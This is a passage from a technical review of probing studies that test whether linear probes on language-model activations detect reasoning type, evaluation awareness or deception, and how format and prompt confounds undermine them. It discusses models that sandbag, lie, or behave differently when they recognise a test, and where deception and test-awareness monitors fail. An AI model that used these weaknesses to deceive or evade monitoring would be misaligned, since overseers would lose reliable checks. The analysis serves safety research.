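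The fourth check carries most of their argument. They used a regression to predict each activation from three things: the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction $\hat{h}_i$ from the activation $h_i$ and trained new probes on the remainder,

$$r_i = h_i - \hat{h}_i$$

Accuracy fell from 100 to about 33.5 per cent for both reasoning type and benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format accounts for the entire separation and that "no reasoning-specific geometry remains".

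### Why the fall was certain

That conclusion depends on counting the benchmark's identity as a feature of format. When a regression's only input is an item's group, its best prediction is the group's average. Regressing out the group therefore means subtracting that average, as *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) notes for a confound with two values. Here is a toy example with four questions, each with a single number as its activation.

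| Type | Benchmark | Activation | After subtracting the benchmark's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | A | 5 | −1 |
| Deductive | A | 7 | 1 |
| Inductive | B | 1 | −1 |
| Inductive | B | 3 | 1 |

Before the subtraction, a threshold of 4 separates the two types perfectly. Afterwards, both types have the values −1 and 1, and no threshold does better than guessing. The example does not specify what the number measures. The last column would be the same whether the number is a response to the layout of benchmark A or the representation of deduction that the researcher hoped to find.

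The same reasoning works for activations of any size. Let $r$ be 1 for a deductive question and −1 for an inductive one, and let $s$ be 1 for benchmark A and −1 for benchmark B. Suppose that the activation is

$$h = r\,u + s\,v + \varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the model's direction for the type of reasoning, $v$ is its direction for the benchmark, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, with an average of zero in each group. Because each type has its own benchmark, $r = s$ for every question. The group averages are $u + v$ and $-(u + v)$, and subtracting them leaves $\varepsilon$. A model that represents only the type ($v = 0$) and a model that represents only the benchmark ($u = 0$) both end up with the same remainder.

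*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from activations, proves the general result that a linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activations. Subtracting the averages makes them all equal, so a linear probe has nothing left to learn. Adding the number of options and the response length to the regression doesn't restore the differences. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its predictions a little, so their averages would have been only nearly equal.) A score of about 33.5 per cent was therefore expected whatever Qwen3-14B represents.

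The theorem covers only the usual training losses for linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the groups have equal averages. Nonlinear classifiers may also recover the label from differences in the groups' shapes.

Switching to a nonlinear probe would not fix the analysis, however. Hamdan and colleagues deliberately regressed the label itself out of data on a bank's customers. The AUROC of a decision tree, which classifies by a series of thresholds, rose from 0.75 to 0.98. They then repeated the test on shuffled data, which carried no information about the label, and the AUROC still rose from 0.52 to 0.98. The regression had leaked the label into the data by shifting the two groups by slightly different amounts, which the tree could detect. So after such a regression, a linear probe can fail and a nonlinear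 one succeed for reasons unrelated to what the data originally contained.

Hamdan and colleagues used the label as its own confound only to study an extreme case, which they thought "unlikely" to occur in practice. It does occur when each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, because the benchmark then identifies the label.

Regression can be useful when a confound is partial. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, discuss predicting a person's sex from a brain scan when men's brains are larger on average. They divide the predictive information into a part related to brain size and a part unrelated to it, and regression keeps the unrelated part. This leaves some information to predict from because some women have larger brains than some men. They also found that the regression has to be fitted separately within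 each training portion of the data, because fitting it once on the whole dataset sometimes pushed accuracy below chance.

The more closely the confound follows the label, the less information remains after correction. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that accuracy can collapse when the two are highly correlated, because the correction also discards much of the real signal. In the data from Sahoo and colleagues, the confound and the label overlap completely, and under Snoek and colleagues' division, none of the information counts as unrelated to the confound.

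Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that regressing out the benchmark may remove genuine signal, and they suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. This milder analysis probably wouldn't show whether the probe detects reasoning either. The near-perfect score on four-option questions suggests that the probe would still succeed, but its success could come from vocabulary or from reasoning.

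The labels themselves provide a better argument. ARC-Challenge questions may call for a mixture of reasoning types, so some of the "inductive" labels are presumably wrong. A probe that tracked reasoning type should therefore disagree with some labels, whereas one that tracked the benchmark could score 100 per cent. This is decent evidence that the probe detects the task, as the paper's title claims. But a probe trained on benchmark labels will use whatever predicts them best, so the same activations could still contain a weaker representation of reasoning type elsewhere.

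### Steering and written answers

Two further experiments might have filled the gap, since neither relies on the regression. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations while it writes. They used the direction from the average activation of one type to the average of another, applied it at layer 32 on questions that the model had previously got wrong, and counted how many it now got right. The figure was 40.0 per cent, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives

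$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} \approx 0.286$$

The experiment used at most 15 questions. The percentages fit a count of exactly 15, with six correct answers for the chosen direction and an average of 4.75 for the random ones. A difference of about one question is weak evidence. With only 20 random directions, $p$ also can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, so the chosen direction would have had to score higher than all of them to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

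The number of corrected answers is also an odd measure of reasoning type. A model could switch from deduction to abduction and still be wrong. It could also get the right answer by chance. Replacing a wrong answer with one of the other three options at random succeeds a third of the time, close to the rate for the random directions. Sahoo and colleagues also measured how often the apparent type of reasoning changed, and described the rates for chosen and random directions as comparable.

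The steering direction has the same confound as the probe. It runs along $u + v$ in the notation above, so it pushes the model towards another type of reasoning and another benchmark at once. Even a clean negative result would leave room for doubt, because steering often fails on properties that a probe can read. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists several such failures, including a 2025 study in which steering stopped working once a model had committed to a line of reasoning, although its activations still encoded uncertainty.

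Wang and Lei did improve accuracy by steering. On deductive questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 49.0 to 55.2 per cent, though Gemma-2-9B gained only half a point. Their directions point from failed to successful attempts, so an improvement is evidence about success rather than about whether the types of reasoning are separate. All three directions also raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Such similar gains would be a little surprising if each direction captured a distinct kind of reasoning.

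In their second experiment, Sahoo and colleagues examined the model's written answers. They wrote a description of each reasoning type, turned the descriptions and the answers into vectors, and assigned each answer to the type with the closest description. The assigned type matched the benchmark's type in 42.5 per cent of cases, against 33.3 per cent by chance. They interpret this to mean that the model reasons in largely the same way across the three types.

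By their own criterion, the result suggests the opposite, since they had stated that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy to the task. If they counted all 750 answers, the standard error at chance is $\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 750}$, or 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5 per cent is more than five standard errors above chance. That doesn't establish adaptation, because an answer about a logic passage may resemble the description of deduction only in vocabulary. But a modest match with three hand-written descriptions is also poor evidence that the model reasons in the same way throughout.

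Sahoo and colleagues switched off Qwen3's extended thinking, to keep its wording from becoming another confound, and probed the activation before the answer began. They would therefore have missed any difference that arises only as the model works through a problem. So neither experiment fills the gap left by the regression. The study gives good reason to distrust perfect separation between benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the model lacks separate representations of the three types of reasoning.

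### Every type in every format

Answering the question requires a dataset in which each type of reasoning appears in every format. Three types and three formats would give nine groups of questions: deduction as a passage with four options, as a short question with four options, and as two observations with two options, then the same for induction and abduction. The topics and vocabulary would also have to match across the groups. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses this kind of crossed design to study whether models recognise a test.

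A purpose-built dataset doesn't automatically have this property. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used about 17,000 artificial problems to train models in each type of reasoning without relying on knowledge of the world. Deduction meant finding values that satisfy a logical formula, induction meant continuing a number sequence, and abduction meant working backwards from a goal. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a probe could separate the types by telling formulas from number sequences.

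*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer for two of the three types. The team wrote 27 sets of terms, such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag", and used them to build 216 abductive and 216 deductive problems, all with three answer options. The same eight patterns of premises occur in both types of problem. Given "All things that were in the bag are white" and "These balls are white", the right abductive answer is that the balls were in the bag, while the right deductive answer is that neither conclusion follows.

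The right answer differs between the two tasks for all eight patterns, so a model's answer is a clue to which kind of inference it made. This is useful because a model may not reason in the way the task requires. Without worked examples, GPT-4 never answered "neither" on the 108 abductive problems where that was correct. Each of these problems allowed a valid deduction, and GPT-4 may well have made it. If it did, labelling the problems "abductive" would give a probe the wrong label for the model's inference.

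To turn this into a probing dataset, a researcher would need to add inductive problems and more formats. The wording of the instructions would also need to vary, because a request for "the most plausible hypothesis" reveals that the problem is abductive. The researcher could train the probe on some wordings and test it on others, and keep only the problems where the model's answer fits the intended reasoning type.

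With such data, the regression that failed on the three benchmarks would become informative. Take the two-type example again, but with half of each format's questions deductive and half inductive. The average activation for a format is now $v$ or $-v$, because the contributions of $u$ cancel. Subtracting it leaves

$$h - s\,v = r\,u + \varepsilon$$

and a linear probe can recover the type if $u$ is large enough to stand out from $\varepsilon$. If the model represents only the format, $u$ is zero and the probe falls to chance. A transfer test from two of the formats to the third would be stricter still, because a direction that depends on the format should fail it.

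## Case 3: recognising a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, so several teams have looked for signs of this ability, called evaluation awareness. Asking the model directly is awkward because the question suggests a test. A probe avoids this problem because it needs only the model's activations on the original prompt. The claim is that models internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests, and that a linear probe can detect the difference.

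As with reasoning types, the two classes of prompts usually come from different sources, but here a researcher built a crossed design to find out how much the difference in sources mattered.

### Questions about being tested

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Their preferred probe came from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with the options "Yes" and "No". They added each answer to the question in turn, recorded the activation at the answer, and subtracted the average for "No" from the average for "Yes". They balanced the option letters so that A did not always mean "Yes".

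They scored each new prompt by averaging the positions of its tokens along this direction. On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), labelled as testing or deployment (ordinary use), the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23. A random direction reached 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation rather than spurious correlations. Their poster, *Probing and Steering LLM Evaluation Awareness*, adds that the probe missed about three in ten test prompts at the chosen threshold (sensitivity 0.69, specificity 0.86).

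They then ran the probe on prompts from four existing tests for deception. It classified all the prompts about insider trading as tests, 94 per cent of those about deliberate underperformance, 81 per cent of the role-playing prompts and 37 per cent of a set of short scenarios that reward lying. They warned that models may already recognise many safety tests.

### Exam questions and chat messages

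The two halves of each training pair differed only in the answer, so the probe could not learn anything from the prompt's layout. But the prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used to score the probe had a flaw. The test prompts included a school maths problem about how many clips Natalia sold, while the deployment prompts included "Generate a poem with 10 lines." A probe that responded to exam-like text would do well on such data. Some of the errors fit this explanation. For example, the probe classified a deployment prompt asking for the three least common values in a list of numbers as a test.

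*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how easy the SAD prompts are to tell apart without a language model. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993. It associated words like "choice" and "would" with tests, and "write" and "me" with real users. Prompt length alone gave 0.595, close to the figure from Nguyen and colleagues, so their baselines were accurate but too weak to reveal that vocabulary separates the prompts. The word classifier had an advantage over the probe because it was trained on SAD's own labels. Its score shows that doing well on SAD is weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary, but it doesn't prove that this probe relied on vocabulary.

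Noël also ran a stricter control on a probe that Manek had built in 2026 from 204 similar questions. He randomly swapped the two answers within pairs, which makes the resulting direction meaningless, and again took the best layer. On four small Qwen2.5 models, the meaningless directions' scores were 70 to 116 per cent as far from chance as Manek's published values. Llama-3.3-70B was not among the models, but its score of 0.816 is well above the 0.69 to 0.71 that Manek's values imply for the largest and smallest of the four, so its result might survive this control. The random direction in the original study was a much weaker control because it was tested at only one layer.

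### Four kinds of prompt

In March 2026, Viliana Devbunova published *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, which varies two properties separately. One is context, meaning whether a prompt comes from a test or from a user. The other is format, meaning whether it has the fixed layout of a benchmark question or is free text. Crossing them gives four groups, or cells:

- test prompts in benchmark format, from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K;
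- test prompts in free text, using the opening line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations;
- user prompts in free text, using the first message of conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats;
- user prompts in benchmark format, which are ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as exam questions.

For the rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 sorted the messages by the kind of reasoning they required and set aside any that fitted none of the three benchmarks. It then turned the rest into multiple-choice questions or maths problems. Its instructions were to keep the original intent, leave out the solution and avoid saying that the prompt was a test. Devbunova also matched the ordinary chat messages to the benchmark questions in length, with 1,076 prompts of each.

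Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, she trained a standard probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, then applied it unchanged to the other two cells. She trained a second, "paired" probe on all four cells. The table compares both probes' results at layer 24 with those of a perfect context detector and a perfect format detector. Each number is the percentage of prompts classified as a test.

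| Prompts | Context detector | Format detector | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual lines | 100 | 0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Chat messages | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 0 | 100 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The two detectors agree on benchmark questions and chat messages, so a dataset with only those two cells can't distinguish them. They disagree on the MuTual lines and the rewrites, and the standard probe behaves like a format detector on both. The figure for the rewrites was between 94 and 95 per cent at every layer reported.

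DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout. The standard probe classified almost none of these as tests, so neither formal language nor machine rewriting is enough to produce that classification. Some of the benchmark rewrites had accidentally included an answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the rewrites as tests, so the answers had been hiding part of the effect.

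The formula used for the reasoning types, $h = r\,u + s\,v + \varepsilon$, shows how much follows from the standard probe's failure. Here $h$ is the activation measured from the overall average, $r$ is 1 for a test prompt and −1 for a user prompt, $s$ is 1 for benchmark format and −1 for free text, and $u$ and $v$ are the model's directions for context and format. In the standard training data $r = s$, so a probe that takes the difference between the two averages learns the direction $u + v$. (Devbunova used logistic regression, but the reasoning is similar.) A rewritten chat message has $r = -1$ and $s = 1$, which gives it an average score of

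$$(u + v)^\top (v - u) = \lVert v\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2$$

and a MuTual line has the same score with the opposite sign. If $v$ is longer than $u$, the probe gets both cells wrong. That would happen if the model had no direction for context at all, but also if it had one that was merely weaker than its direction for format.

Devbunova makes the same distinction. She concludes that probes trained in the usual way can't isolate evaluation context, but she explicitly does not claim that models lack a representation of it. She also notes that she tested only linear probes on a single model.

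### What the paired probe learned

She concludes, more optimistically, that the paired probe "successfully learns the underlying concept" once format no longer predicts the label. In the formula, training on all four cells in equal numbers cancels $v$ and leaves $u$. But $u$ is the average difference between the test prompts and the user prompts, which includes differences due to their sources. All the user prompts, but none of the test prompts, originally came from ShareGPT. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the rest, and only the rewrites were written by DeepSeek-V3. A probe could learn to recognise these four collections without learning what a test is.

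The paired probe's high score is also easier to achieve than it looks, because Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four cells. If the cells' average activations are distinct enough, a linear probe can separate them under almost any labelling. It could probably learn to separate benchmark questions and chat messages from MuTual lines and rewrites, a split that matches neither context nor format. Training a probe on that split would show how much of the paired probe's success was guaranteed in advance.

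In a better test, reported in an appendix to the study, Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to check whether models refuse. By her definition these are test prompts, but the paired probe classified none of them as tests. She treats this as a reason not to use such probes as safety monitors, but it is also the only result for the paired probe on sources missing from its training data. Harmful requests differ from benchmark questions in topic as well as source, so this is a hard test, but a probe that had learned the concept should have classified at least some of them correctly.

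### What counts as the right answer

The crossed design labels a prompt by its source, but evaluation awareness concerns whether the model takes the prompt for a test. A chat message rewritten with four lettered options looks like an exam question, and a model could reasonably take it for one. If so, a probe that read the model's view perfectly would classify the message as a test, which would count as an error under the crossed design.

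There is some evidence that this happens. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a range of open models classify Devbunova's prompts. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, down from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts. It correctly classified more than 90 per cent of the test prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the user prompts in that format, which is the same mistake the standard probe made. The model may therefore rely mainly on benchmark layout to recognise a test. If so, the probe could be reading the model's judgement correctly even though that judgement is shallow.

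Nayan and colleagues argue that the internal signal reflects more than format, since a probe trained on the original SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions that confused the models' own answers. This is fairly weak support, because word counts easily separate the classes in SAD and rewording can leave many of the original cues in place.

### Sixteen matched pairs

Another approach is to remove the format difference from the training data. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (August 2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, using 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues had written the year before. In each pair, one prompt contains a phrase like "You are talking to a real user" and the other a phrase like "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The two prompts match in style, length and topic. The probe is the average difference between their activations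 at the last token. Heidari and colleagues computed it for six models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters.

Heidari and colleagues evaluated the direction on four datasets. They used GSM8K, TruthfulQA and chat messages from WildChat to set a classification threshold, but computed the AUROC only on 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, against 100 from WildChat, with ten different samples. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in every model, but fell below chance at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron-49B, it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that. When they averaged over all tokens in that model instead, the middle layers did separate the two sets, but with the opposite sign from the one calibrated on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, whereas a direction for "test" should keep the same sign across benchmarks.

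They acknowledge that their test sets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on such features because its training pairs hold them fixed. That argument is only partly right. The gap between the average scores of the two test sets is

$$\hat v^\top\big(\bar a_{\text{WildChat}} - \bar a_{\text{MASK}}\big)$$

where $\hat v$ is the probe's direction and each $\bar a$ is an average activation. The difference in brackets includes everything that distinguishes MASK from WildChat. Matching ensures that the style of the training pairs did not shape $\hat v$. It doesn't ensure that $\hat v$ is at right angles to style. If a model associates the word "evaluator" with formal or contrived prompts, the direction will pick these up in MASK too, whether or not the model takes them for a test.

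Besides the statistical uncertainty of such a small set, sixteen pairs leave open how much the result depends on their wording. Noël presented the same tasks with six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing ordinary use, and built a direction from each of the 36 combinations. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles). Directions from different wordings had a cosine of only about 0.37. On four Qwen2.5 models, the choice of wording determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of tests, with correlations from −0.99 to 0.94. Addressing this problem would take more wordings rather than more tasks in the same wording.

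So the two studies don't conflict. Devbunova's standard probe had the confound in its training data, and she exposed it with new test prompts. Heidari and colleagues removed the confound from their training data but left it in their test data. Applying the 16-pair direction unchanged to Devbunova's four cells would connect the results, but neither study did this.

Looking for differences within a single dataset also takes the source out of the comparison. Heidari and colleagues used 1,000 MASK prompts to check whether the model mentioned a test more often on prompts that the probe rated as more test-like. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for most models random directions did just as well. However, the models hardly ever mentioned a test, so there was little to predict.

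Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, got round this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to print § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep any mention of the test out of its reasoning. The symbol gives each prompt its own label, whatever dataset it came from. They then took a direction computed on the original model from 16 pairs from Hua and colleagues, and checked whether its reading just before the reasoning began predicted the symbol.

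The 16-pair direction predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.48 on WildChat, and 0.49 and 0.44 on two sets of prompts designed for studying evaluation awareness. It reached 0.93 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, but the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. The near-chance results are the most direct evidence against reading the direction as a detector of evaluation awareness, though they come from one specially trained model, whose symbol mostly follows exam-like cues. The activations did contain the signal, since another probe, trained on the original model's reasoning about tests, reached 0.79 on WildChat.

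The 16-pair direction did affect the model's behaviour. When Donnelly and colleagues added it to the activations at several layers, the share of WildChat answers with the symbol rose from 15 to 38 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share to about 1 per cent. A direction can evidently change whether a model treats a prompt as a test without identifying which prompts the model already treats that way.

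## Case 4: detecting deception

A deception probe should detect whether the model itself is trying to mislead someone, whereas a truth probe classifies statements. Examples of deception are hard to collect because models rarely deceive anyone unprompted, so researchers instruct a model to lie or put it in a scenario where it has an incentive to lie. The model's activations then also contain information about the instruction or scenario, and a probe can score well using only that information.

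### One fact, two instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the probe that most later studies re-test. They paired each of a set of simple factual statements with two instructions to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the same sentence with "a deceptive person" in place of "an honest person". They inserted the statement as the model's reply and trained a linear probe on the reply's activations to predict which instruction preceded it. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe was trained on activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the ending that made the sentence true or false.

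The two replies in a pair contain the same words, so a text-only baseline restricted to the replies would score at chance. But the instructions match the label in every pair, and the activations in a reply depend on all the text before it. The probe could have learned to detect an intention to deceive, or only the mention of a deceptive person in the prompt.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then applied the probe to more realistic scenarios. In one, the model plays a trader who must decide whether to admit using inside information. In another, it deliberately underperforms on some tasks (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, which is high for a probe trained on factual statements.

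A probe also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. They set theirs to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies, and warned that the result was unstable because a small change, such as using another layer, could greatly alter the share of deceptive replies the probe caught. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, add that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

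When Cooney re-implemented the method, the probe matched the published result, catching 96 per cent of deceptive role-playing replies, only if the re-implementation included an apparent error from the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each ordinary reply and sets the threshold from those averages, but the code set it from the individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary replies. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2 per cent. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which uses no threshold.

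### Ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B-IT and tested it on ten deception datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' collection and a later benchmark, Liars' Bench. The average AUROC was 0.689, with a range from 0.374 on MASK questions about facts the model had learned to 0.984 on a game whose prompt included an instruction to lie. For nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore contained information that separated the labels, but the transferred probe often failed to detect it.

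Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes trained with different instruction pairs, sets of facts, layers and tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in scores and the set of facts for 2.5 per cent. They infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. However, the instruction is the only difference within a training pair, so its wording would matter just as much if the probes had learned to recognise prompts. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness were similarly sensitive to wording.

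They also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The single probe that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they made this choice using the test scores, and the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in 45 per cent of trials, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance, so luck alone does not explain which probe does best. However, both halves share a format as well as a type of deception, and either could explain why the same probe does best on both.

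A better test used 16 artificial datasets, one per type. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of them, compared with about 3 expected by chance. This is evidence that the type matters somewhat, but it hasn't yet led to a better general detector. When Cooney trained probes on these more varied instructions for 31 models, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

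### Rankings in reverse

In August 2026, a forum study tested transfer between three of the datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The researcher first reproduced nine published AUROC values exactly from the released scores, then trained new probes on five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Within the role-playing dataset, the new probes' scores rose with model size, from 0.863 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.908 with 3 billion and 0.936 with 8 billion.

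When probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, their average score over 30 tests was only 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked the deceptive replies below the honest ones. A high score within one dataset can therefore be a poor guide to the score on another. The low scores don't refute the original result, because the probes learned from role-playing scenarios instead of paired instructions, and the small models processed replies that the 70-billion-parameter model had written.

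Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 models with datasets of 2,000 examples each. One contained factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, another contained role-playing conversations, and the third came from MASK. These are the AUROC values for the model with 27 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on role-playing | Tested on MASK |
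|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-playing | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Probes sometimes transfer better than this. *Rift* (2026) reports an average score of 0.873 for transfer between formats for eliciting a lie, and a perfect score when a probe trained on English lies was applied to four other languages. It describes the transfer between formats as partly entangled with prompt structure, but the result across languages held when the prompts had the same length.

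### Which layer, which tokens

The sandbagging result depends heavily on the analysis. For Llama-3.1-8B, the forum study took activations from a little over a quarter of the way through the model and got 0.157, which suggests that the probe is badly misleading. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained on role-playing and averaged over the reply, but they used layer 15 and got 0.606, which suggests that the probe is weakly useful. Their grading and data scaling differed too, so the layer may not explain the whole gap.

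Kumar reports an even larger effect. When the 27-billion-parameter model had to answer in a Shakespearean, childlike, slangy or sarcastic style, the probe trained on plain answers averaged 0.485. After training on answers in four other styles as well, it averaged 0.983, and Kumar concludes that the narrow training data had caused the failure. But the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and the probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 there on the same four test styles. Most of the improvement came with the change of layer, and the extra styles added about 0.06.

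The choice of tokens to average also matters. A probe that scores whole replies usually averages the activations of all their tokens. In a long multiple-choice reply, most of these tokens are reasoning and only the last few give the answer. A follow-up to the forum study compared averaging over the whole reply with averaging over its final four tokens. The researcher trained a separate role-playing probe for each method on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and applied both probes to 912 sandbagging replies. They then replaced each reply with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer, kept the original labels, and applied the probes again.

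| Tokens averaged | Original replies | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Someone who averaged over the whole reply could conclude that the original format had been hiding the signal, while someone who used the final four tokens could conclude that the format had been supplying it. Even the reversed ranking of the original replies appears under only one of the two rules. The difference between the two changes was 0.400 (95 per cent interval 0.350 to 0.448). That interval accounts for variation from the choice of test replies but not from retraining the probes. The fixed sentence removed both the reasoning and the format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format.

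Natarajan and colleagues had found that the choice of tokens explained only 0.6 per cent of the variation in their scores. The two findings are compatible, because a choice that helps on one dataset and hurts on another can have little effect on average scores.

### Taking out the giveaway text

If a prompt tells the model to sandbag, or the model's written reasoning mentions sandbagging, a probe could succeed by picking up those words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out the text that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

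Part of that drop may instead occur because the filter removes an instruction to lie before the model processes the text, leaving no deceptive state for the probe to detect. The paper therefore also used models trained to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On those models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text.

Models trained to deceive are a useful check, but they may not be deceiving anyone. Such a model might have learned to give wrong answers without representing them as wrong. Cooney surveyed seven families of models that other teams had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If a model has no such belief, a probe that scores at chance on it has not necessarily failed.

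### Artefacts, kinds of deception and wrong labels

Poor transfer has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The probe may have learned an artefact of its training set, "deception" may cover several things that models represent differently, or the labels in the test set may be wrong.

Kumar's facts dataset allows a direct test for an artefact because the model didn't always obey the instruction to deceive, and between 29 and 41 per cent of the replies labelled deceptive were correct answers. A probe that detected false answers should have ranked these replies with the honest ones. For the 27-billion-parameter model, however, the probe separated deceptive examples from honest ones almost equally well whether the deceptive examples were real lies (AUROC 1.000) or correct answers (0.998). The probe evidently tracked the instruction to deceive, or some state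 the instruction produced, rather than whether the model lied. Kumar points out that this state could be an intention to deceive. Distinguishing such an intention from simple recognition of the prompt would require lies the model told without being instructed to.

A text-only baseline did not reveal the problem. It scored between about 0.48 and 0.56 on the smallest and largest models, which Kumar takes as a sign that the probe uses more than surface text. But the activations reflected the instructions, and the baseline can't have included them, because they would have given the labels away.

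If there are several kinds of deception, how well a probe transfers should depend on the kind even when the format stays the same. Testing this requires a crossed design, such as concealment and fabrication each tested in both free dialogue and multiple-choice questions. If so, a probe trained on concealment in dialogue should work on concealment in multiple-choice questions but not on fabrication in dialogue. The reverse pattern would indicate that the probe had learned the format. The 16 artificial datasets from Natarajan and colleagues are a step toward such a design, but Kumar's three datasets differ in both kind of deception and format at once.

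Kumar nevertheless concludes that the kinds of deception occupy separate regions of the activation space, because retraining each probe at the best layer for the test dataset didn't improve transfer. But three datasets with different artefacts would also produce separate directions. Kumar's average transfer score for the 27-billion-parameter model before retraining, 0.602, also doesn't match the six transfer scores in the table above, which average 0.42.

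Yoo and Skapars found some evidence for a shared signal. They split the role-playing activations into 100 components and searched for a subset on which a probe trained on role-playing would work for sandbagging. Using about 14 components raised the score from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging replies that the search had not used. However, the search used labels from other sandbagging replies. Many of the 100 components will separate the sandbagging labels a little, and in roughly half of them the role-playing probe's weight will have the right sign by chance. A search that keeps those components could succeed without any common representation of deception. Repeating the search with shuffled role-playing labels would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

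Wrong labels have a more predictable effect. Suppose that a share $a$ of the replies labelled deceptive are really honest, that a share $b$ of those labelled honest are really deceptive, and that the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores. A probe whose true AUROC is $A$ will then have a measured AUROC of

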